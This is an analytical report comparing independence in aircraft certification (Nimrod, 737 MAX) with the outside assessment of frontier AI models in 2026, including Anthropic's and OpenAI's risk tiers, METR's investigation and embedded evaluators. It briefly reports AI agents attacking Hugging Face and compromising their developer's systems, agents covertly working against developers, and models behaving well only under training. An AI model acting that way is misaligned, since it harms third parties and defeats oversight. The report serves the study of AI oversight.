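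Boeing surveyed its delegated employees about pressure in 2016, during certification of the MAX. Of just over 500 respondents, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

The survey covered Boeing's delegated employees in general, not only those who worked on the MAX, and people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer. It measured perceptions, so it cannot show that anyone approved something they thought unsafe. But the second figure is troubling even if the first is too high, because a regulator that relies on employees to report pressure will learn little from those who are afraid to report it.

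The pressure continued after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests during the MAX's recertification. Those tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, a time that the original classification had got wrong.

### Competence, time and access

A sceptic could argue that the checkers in both cases failed because they lacked expertise, time or information, and that more independence would have changed nothing.

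The evidence on the FAA supports much of this. Its engineers did not work for Boeing or depend on it for their pay, yet they missed the problem. Insurance Journal (2019) quotes the international panel's finding of "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the MAX's new design. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) adds that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS and that Boeing withheld key information from it. Changing who the engineers reported to within the FAA could not have made up for the missing expertise and information.

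But the reading fits Boeing's delegated employees poorly. They had the expertise, worked close to the design and could ask its designers questions, though they lacked independence. Several of them knew about the test pilot's slow response in the simulator and did not tell the FAA. The FAA relied on people inside Boeing for competence and access and mostly on people outside it for independence, and information did not pass reliably between the two groups.

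The table compares the three groups of checkers. Its last row is not a dimension of independence, but it helps to explain the results.

| | QinetiQ on the Nimrod | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | The FAA's own engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the work they checked | BAE, then the ministry's team | Their own company | Another organization |
| Who managed them | QinetiQ | Boeing | The FAA |
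| Who paid for them | The customer, which wrote the third phase | Boeing | The government |
| Assumption they shared with the developer | A long record showed that the aircraft was safe | Pilots would respond quickly | Pilots would respond quickly |
| How much of the evidence they examined | None of BAE's reports | Much of it, from inside the company | Too little to understand MCAS |

The sceptic can draw a different argument about the Nimrod from *DesCert* (2022), a study of how to design systems so that they are easier to certify. It notes that the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had little practical guidance on how to construct one. It also argues that if a safety case covered every source of failure in full detail, no evaluator would have the resources to find all its flaws. The Nimrod's safety case drew attention away from the simple requirement to keep fuel and ignition sources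 apart.

This is a fair warning about large safety cases, and it would be a good defence for an adviser who had read the reports and missed H73, but QinetiQ's staff had not read them. They had time to do so, since the work lasted four years, although the budget may have limited how many hours they were paid to work.

A better reason for caution, given in *Ethical Assurance* (2021), is that industries develop safety cases so differently that it is hard to tell which features of a safety case, or of the culture around it, make accidents more or less likely. Two accidents are too few to show this. Inquiries examine the projects that ended in disaster, and nobody has counted the projects with similar advisers and delegation that ended well.

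Even so, the two cases call for different remedies. The ministry could have asked QinetiQ which documents it had read and what it had concluded about each open hazard. Similar questions would not have helped the FAA, whose problem started earlier. Someone outside Boeing needed to challenge the four-second assumption before the classification was final, preferably by testing ordinary airline pilots in a simulator without telling them what would fail.

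The Nimrod inquiry shows that a body can also be independent without full formal separation. Pennington points out that the inquiry sat in Ministry of Defence premises and that some of its staff were on loan from the ministry. Yet he considers its independence beyond doubt because of its conclusions and because it named the people it blamed.

### Reforms after the Nimrod

The British government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. The Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) lists 62 as accepted in full and 18 in principle. The main result was the Authority itself, which began work on 1 April 2010. FlightGlobal reported plans for a staff of 250 under a senior officer, independent of the people who fly and maintain the aircraft day to day.

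The new authority does not decide whether an aircraft may enter service. Blackburn's *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable* quotes the government's statement that the chiefs of the individual services must keep that responsibility, while the authority provides assurance. The inquiry had recommended that the authority take on more of this work, which was one of the four recommendations the government rejected. The government's choice is defensible, because a commander who sends people up in an aircraft should not be able to say that somebody else declared it safe. But it leaves the final decision with the people who most need the aircraft.

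Haddon-Cave wanted regulation and auditing to be more independent, but he also wanted the organization that operates the aircraft to write its own safety case, instead of paying the manufacturer to do it, and to keep it short and easy to understand. These recommendations are compatible because the people who live with the risk should think it through, and someone separate should then check their work. He also proposed the name "Risk Case" so that writers would not start by assuming the aircraft was safe, but the government rejected the name.

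### Reforms after the 737 MAX

According to Insurance Journal (2021), the Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process for the MAX. Punishing rule-breaking would therefore not have been enough. The Inspector General made 14 recommendations to change the process and the FAA's oversight of Boeing's unit, and the FAA agreed with all of them. The FAA also set up an advisory board of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the changes to MCAS.

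Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions deal directly with what went wrong:

- The FAA must approve each new member of a company's delegated unit, so the company no longer has the only say.
- Managers who interfere with members of the unit can face civil penalties.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot.
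- The FAA must review and validate assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings that depend on them.

The act kept delegation. The last provision matters most for a function like MCAS because it requires an outsider to examine the assumption that determines the classification. The other provisions make it easier for delegated employees to speak up, but they would have helped only if somebody had first doubted the four-second assumption.

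Protecting the employees has proved difficult. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its unit, which reduced opportunities for interference, but that retaliation was still possible through decisions on pay and furloughs. This resembles the problem NASA's safety staff had with project budgets, except that it affects the pay of individual employees.

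In October 2024, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that the FAA still had difficulty handling allegations of undue pressure at Boeing. The audit covered production of the 737 and 787 rather than their design. It found that weaknesses in the FAA's oversight limited the agency's ability to identify and resolve production problems, and it made 16 recommendations.

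The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's authorization in 2025 for three years. It also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates, which each finished aircraft needs before delivery, for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had taken over this task for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, the agency and the company issued the certificates in alternate weeks.

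Alternating lets the FAA compare the defects its own inspectors find with those Boeing's employees report, which neither full delegation nor full control allows. If Boeing's employees consistently report fewer defects on similar aircraft during their weeks, the FAA has a reason to ask why. The FAA can't make this comparison for design approval, because an aircraft type usually has only one safety analysis. If the FAA accepts a wrong assumption in that analysis, every aircraft built to the design has the same flaw.

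## Who assesses frontier AI models in 2026, and how independent they are

Boeing's own estimate of the danger posed by MCAS helped determine how closely outsiders examined it. Developers of frontier AI have at least as much control over outside scrutiny. They judge how dangerous a new model is, and they usually choose its outside assessors and negotiate what those assessors may see and publish. Pledges, codes and laws now cover outside assessment, but few require a more independent assessor for a more dangerous model.

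### How developers place a model in a risk tier

A risk tier is a class that a developer or a law assigns to an AI model according to the harm it could cause. OpenAI's two main tiers are High and Critical, which it applies separately to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could create new ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

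The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It has four thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1: known weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep up filters, access controls and security measures |
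| CB-2: novel weapons | Replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Extend equally strong protections to more kinds of use |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage, from a position of trust, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, and on how staff monitor it |
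| Automated research and development (R&D) | Replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | Log all critical development work, test the model's alignment and publish reports with external review |

The R&D threshold has the most precise definition. "Dramatic acceleration" means at least double the normal rate of progress, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling every researcher's productivity might fall far short of that.

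Version 3.4 also clarifies that progress has not dramatically accelerated if AI tools only keep it at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed by half. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives less reason to expect a sudden speed-up. This is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means that AI could be doing much of the research before the model reaches the tier with the strictest requirements.

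Engineers can compare a SIL with a permitted failure rate, but these tiers depend mostly on judgement. It therefore matters a lot who makes that judgement, as it does with industrial safety systems. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the R&D threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

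### Who decides inside the company

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, oversees the Preparedness Framework. It reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, and judges the remaining risk. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees its decisions. Some members of the group may have had no part in building a particular model, but they work for the executives who decide whether to release it.

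OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might belong in the Critical tier for cyberattacks. OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September. It had a commercial reason to choose a lower tier, since a Critical model needs stronger safeguards even before release. The decision therefore counts in favour of OpenAI's classification process, but it doesn't show how the company would treat a borderline case that nobody outside had heard about.

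eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An outside assessor would first have to determine which document's tiers apply.

Anthropic makes its decisions through Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The process has four steps:

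1. Internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide on development and deployment.
4. They send their decision and the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors.

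The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out, and receives reports of possible violations. Staff can report to someone else, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. But the officer both approves the risk assessment and is responsible for making the policy work. EN 50129 would not allow an assessor to be part of the project in that way.

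The board and the trust must approve a report themselves only if a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger competitors' models already pose. Requiring their approval is sensible because this argument is always tempting in a race, and every developer can make it at the same time.

Anthropic also shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 all regular staff could see it, but they now get a version with a few redactions. The 200 or more who read the full report may well notice something its authors missed, but they are employees, and presumably many of them own shares in the company.

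### When Anthropic must use an external reviewer

Anthropic's policy requires an external review if a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic considers past the R&D threshold and the report's public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions for themselves. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, calls the capability condition "a very high bar".

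A model could therefore cross the CB-2 threshold, where the worst outcome is a pandemic, without triggering a compulsory external review. The condition on redactions is based on the assumption that outsiders with the whole report can do the reviewer's work. They could check the report's reasoning, but Anthropic would not have to answer their questions.

Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report. The trust must approve the reviewers that Anthropic selects. This approval requirement resembles the EN 50129 rule that someone other than the supplier must accept the assessor, except that the trust is part of Anthropic's governance. The trust could still make a difference, because it can request a review that the chief executive does not want.

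The policy has detailed rules on conflicts of interest:

- The reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.
- The individual reviewers and their superiors may not have one either.
- They may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company.
- The organization's revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

These rules go further than IEC 61508's definition of an independent organization, which does not mention personal relationships, but they do not specify who pays the reviewer. They also require expertise in how tests of AI models can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it is being trained.

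The timing of the review is much weaker, because the reviewer's comments can appear after the chief executive has approved the report and may have acted on it. If Anthropic submits a report to its board on 1 March, it has until 8 March to send the report to the reviewer, who then has 30 days to publish comments, so they might not appear until 7 April. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the review before the board sees the report, but has not promised to.

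Risk Reports also cover models that are already in public use. When Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes its own risk analysis, which the external review requirement does not cover. IEC 61508, by contrast, requires an assessment before the hazard is present.

Reviewers see almost everything in the report, since Anthropic may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. However, version 3.4 lets the company divide the sections among several reviewers. This makes it easier to find an expert for each subject, but perhaps no outsider will judge whether the report as a whole is sound. Reviewers can publish their disagreements and criticize how Anthropic treated them, but they cannot delay a release.

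About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. In functional safety terms this is an audit, and a company could pass it even if its risk judgments were wrong. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In its policy, Anthropic calls the current external reviews an experiment, because no established organizations or procedures exist for them.

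### What METR could see after the Hugging Face incident

So far, outside scrutiny has depended more on invitations than on written triggers. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then let outsiders study how the agents had behaved. The team consisted of two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work.

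METR and OpenAI agreed on the investigation on 29 July, and no authority ordered it. METR took no payment, as is its standard policy, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR had recently published its view of what such an investigation needs, which The Decoder summarizes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The table compares those needs with the access METR got.

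| What METR thought investigators need | What METR had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | It could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, with small parts missing from most of them |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
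| The ability to search the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the training was out of scope |

METR's access improved as the work went on. OpenAI first invited the team for two days and gave it about 285 records that the company had selected. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided almost 1,200 records chosen by a simple search. Some of these overlapped with the first set. The team spent six days on site in total and significantly revised its report. If OpenAI had refused the later visits, METR could have published only a weaker report with more caveats.

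The scope was narrower than the access. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had proposed, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period, which ended on 13 July, although its agents continued to compromise its own systems after that date. The agreement excluded several questions that matter a great deal for safety:

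- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- whether its own investigation and planned remedies were adequate.

METR could explain what the agents had done but could not say whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. A functional safety assessor would have had to ask about the fix.

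OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report except a general description of the scope and terms. OpenAI limited the report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private version had more than a hundred, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions. This kind of statement is valuable because readers can't see what was removed and rely on the assessor to tell them whether it matters.

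Many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators could not read them all themselves. They used AI agents for much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and the investigators warned that they had probably missed some of the agents' mistakes.

METR also disclosed that it depends on good relations with developers and knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It admits that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can therefore still have a reason to please the developer, as long as the developer controls access to the evidence. Even so, METR examined far more of the evidence than QinetiQ did before approving the Nimrod's safety case, and METR was open about what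 it hadn't seen.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would examine training as well as finished models, report incidents, and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

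Anthropic started with METR, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report.

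Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted information. These terms are a clear improvement on those for METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models but approved which non-public information it could disclose.

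METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

- **Level one** evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Level two** evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
- **Level three** evaluators have access like an employee's, with similar rights to publish.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at level one and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator. Anthropic describes these partnerships as early-stage.

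OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organizations, which it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
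- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find faults.

Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. That makes it partly an adviser, and European railway assessors are not allowed to advise on a system they assess. Goodfire's work could make the models safer, but it is a poor substitute for an assessment.

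Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the pilot builds on joint work with OpenAI, in which Apollo tested OpenAI's training methods for preventing covert misbehaviour. This gives Apollo's six evaluators a head start on a project that lasts only four months, but it also makes them more likely to share some of OpenAI's assumptions. OpenAI's protocols do include sections on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

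Critics argue that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organizations seem to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they talk substantively. The blogger thezvi praises the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but considers the pledge of employee-level access unfulfilled. OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

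The rule on employees matters most when one of them has a problem to report. For example, an engineer might know that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend while a model was in use. She is not on the approved list, so if she contacts Apollo, OpenAI will learn of it before she can explain. If an approved colleague tells Apollo instead, Apollo can publish the fact only if it finds independent evidence or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

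Employees who must identify themselves before they speak are likely to stay silent, as several of Boeing's delegated employees did about the test pilot's slow response. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but confidentiality agreements with the assessors could protect most of them without revealing which employees had talked.

Before the terms of Anthropic's arrangement with METR were public, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit.

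The objection about authority is the most serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The objection about social ties is weaker because the field is so small that strict rules might exclude most people who understand the models. The ties can also be disclosed and managed, for example by assigning staff who have none. The six METR employees are few for a company with as many projects as Anthropic, though they may still be able to examine the riskiest decisions.

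METR manages its own staff, so they are more independent than the "embedded" checkers that the National Academies committee described. The main difference between METR's staff and checkers in the committee's classical arrangement is that METR's staff don't work for a customer who could refuse to accept the system.

### Governments and their rules

A public body could have the authority that private evaluators lack. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", a class that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model in addition to their own tests, with two exemptions:

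- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process.
- The developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exemption for a failed search makes a developer test any claim that only its own people are competent, through a public call that qualified outsiders can answer. IEC 61508 does not require such a test. The exemption for similar models is riskier because the developer makes the comparison. Calling a new model similar to an old one could hide a new danger, as calling the 737 MAX a variant of an existing aircraft did.

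Under the code, the developer chooses the evaluators and decides what to do about their findings. A bad finding could lead the European Commission to use its power to make the developer restrict or withdraw the model, but the evaluator has no such power.

The British government employs and pays the staff of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests some frontier models before release under agreements with the developers. A developer can't cut the institute's budget or offer it another contract, so it is more financially independent than any private evaluator. But it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to unreleased models, and it has no power to stop a release.

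In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary as well. Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed it in September 2026 and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its four agreements support that commitment, and Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access. The accord evidently allows very different arrangements, since METR has much broader access at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI.

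At the state level, Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, so a developer could release several models between audits. Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, took other approaches. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required certain AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill would have required assessors to be more independent for more dangerous models.

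SB 813's approach is attractive because a state official would decide which bodies can certify. But developers could still seek out the most lenient body, and the legal defence would give them an incentive to do so. AB 1405 could have made such leniency easier to punish, but only if somebody outside the audit discovered it.

Courts provide another form of scrutiny. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that it would not voluntarily show an evaluator. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and lawyers look for evidence of liability, which may not help engineers make the next model safer.

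### What decides how independent the assessor is

The table compares the main arrangements in place by November 2026 for assessing models. "Independence rises with" refers to whatever brings in a more independent assessor.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who assesses | Who selects and pays | Access | Can a finding stop a release? | Independence rises with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External review under Anthropic's policy | A significantly redacted report on a model past the R&D threshold, or a request from the trust | Outside experts | Anthropic selects and the trust approves. No rule on payment | Nearly the whole Risk Report, possibly divided among reviewers | No | Risk tier, at one threshold |
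| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's pledge | Six METR employees | Anthropic selects. METR's standard policy is to take no payment | Similar to internal risk assessors | No | Nothing |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI's pledge and the White House accord | Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | OpenAI selects | Chosen for each assessment | No | Nothing |
| EU Code of Practice | A model with systemic risk, unless exempt | Qualified outside evaluators | The developer selects | Enough for the tests | Only if the Commission acts | Class of model, in one step |
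| UK AI Security Institute | Agreement with the developer | Government specialists | The government pays, and the developer agrees to take part | Negotiated | No | Nothing |

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has also used outside testers before releasing models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes tests of GPT-5 for risks such as deception and cyberattacks, and treats them as a supplement to the company's own evaluations. The High and Critical tiers change which safeguards OpenAI needs, but neither requires a more independent assessor.

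Only Anthropic's policy and the EU code link independence to danger, and each does so in a single step, whereas IEC 61508 uses three degrees of independence. None of the arrangements in the table grades independence by the developer's size or revenue, although a larger company could more easily afford a strict assessment.

A developer can also give the most independence to an assessor that doesn't review the risk where independence is most needed. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed the CB-2 threshold, it would extend its safeguards, but its policy would not automatically give more independence to SecureBio, which reviews the chapter on that risk and still needs permission to publish. METR, which focuses on how models behave, would keep its much stronger rights. Anthropic has good reason to be careful with information about biological weapons, and it has said it will consider giving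 SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. Redacting the dangerous details would protect the public without giving Anthropic control over SecureBio's conclusions.

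## Whether an AI model can count as an independent verifier

The outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had too many records to read, so they used agents running on one of the models under investigation to do much of the reading. Developers also have too few human reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because the company's model, Claude, writes code faster than people can check it. An obvious remedy is to have a model do the checking too. In aviation, DO-178C already lets a tool replace the independent person if its check is equivalent to a human's.

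### From self-review to a competitor's model

Suppose a model writes a filter that should let AI agents contact only approved websites, including example.com. The code accepts any address that ends in "example.com", so it also accepts badexample.com, which a stranger could register.

If the same model reviews the filter in the same session, its input still contains the reasoning that led it to compare only the ends of addresses. The review may catch slips, but the model is checking its own work, which DO-178C and EN 50129 both rule out where they require independent verification.

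A fresh copy of the model, given only the requirement and the code, doesn't have the earlier reasoning, but it has the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. It is more like the same engineer with no memory of the job than like a colleague. It would still be likely to repeat the mistake even if the developer gave it its own role on the organization chart.

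A different model from the same company has different weights, but largely the same people probably chose its training data and decided which behaviour to reward. EN 50129 defines independence as freedom from the same intellectual, commercial or management entity, and this model would be unlikely to meet any part of that definition.

A competitor's model comes closest to being independent. Its makers didn't work on the filter and don't report to the developer's managers. But both companies probably trained their models on much of the same public code, including code with this mistake. The developer still chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides what to do with the result. It also has to send unreleased code to a rival.

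An AI model could not be the assessor under IEC 61508, which requires a competent person, department or organization. It could only supply evidence to the assessor. DO-178C allows more automated verification, but a model's check is hardly equivalent to a second person's if the model tends to miss the same faults as the author.

### What shared mistakes cost

If a piece of work has 1,000 faults and the developer and the checker each miss 10% of them, the number that get past both depends on whether the two miss the same ones.

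| | Separate causes | Half of the developer's misses are also the checker's |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the developer misses | 100 | 100 |
| Faults the checker misses | 100 | 100 |
| Faults both miss | 10 | 50 |
| Share that gets through | 1% | 5% |

The share that gets through is *m* × *s*, where *m* is the developer's miss rate and *s* is the fraction of those misses that the checker also misses. If the two sets of misses have separate causes, *s* is the checker's ordinary miss rate, 10%. In the last column, *s* is 50%.

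The checker's own record is the same in both columns, so testing the checker alone would not reveal the difference. A checker that misses more faults can even be the better choice if it misses them for reasons unrelated to the developer's. If such a checker misses 30% of faults, only 3% get past both it and the developer.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the versions run side by side and vote. Engineers once hoped that this would give the versions separate causes of failure. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

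Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, every program ran on the same million random inputs, and the researchers compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

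Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent, and eight programs failed together on two inputs.

The causes were ordinary human misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. Others handled only one of the two ways that three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from different universities also had coincident failures, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others.

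Adding a second version still reduced failures substantially. Based on the failure counts in the paper, an average program failed about 700 times in the million tests, while an average pair failed together about 13 times. If the failures had been independent, an average pair would have failed together less than once. In some of the joint failures, the two programs would also have given different wrong answers, which a comparison could catch.

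Proponents of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the experiment used one small problem and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. But their main conclusion is only that nobody should assume independence without evidence. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot supply that evidence for the most critical software, because the failures of interest are too rare.

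Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models have made each version cheap to produce. Twenty-seven runs of one model would have much more in common than the 27 students, who had different teachers and textbooks.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two different models choose the same wrong answer. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two models picking at random among the wrong options would choose the same one a third of the time on one leaderboard and about 13% of the time on the other.

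| | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 60% | 42% |
| Extra agreement if the same company made both | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |

The last row helps in choosing between a sister model and a competitor's as the checker. Using a model from a different company reduced agreement on errors by only a few percentage points, and most of the excess agreement remained. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when different companies had made them. A developer that picks the best available checker may therefore get one that tends to miss the same errors as the model it checks.

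Different company names are not a reliable sign that two models are independent either. A Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

These percentages count only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the *s* of the formula. They are still relevant when a model marks answers by comparing them with its own, because it passes a wrong answer if it gave the same one. Kim and colleagues found that models used this way overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same company.

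Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether a model used as a judge is also more lenient towards models that resemble it. Their measure of resemblance starts from a simple correction for chance:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. In the example with 1,000 faults, a developer and checker that miss faults for separate reasons would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they share half their misses, they agree on 90%, so k is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The researchers' version of k also distinguishes one wrong answer from another and uses the probability a model gives to each option.

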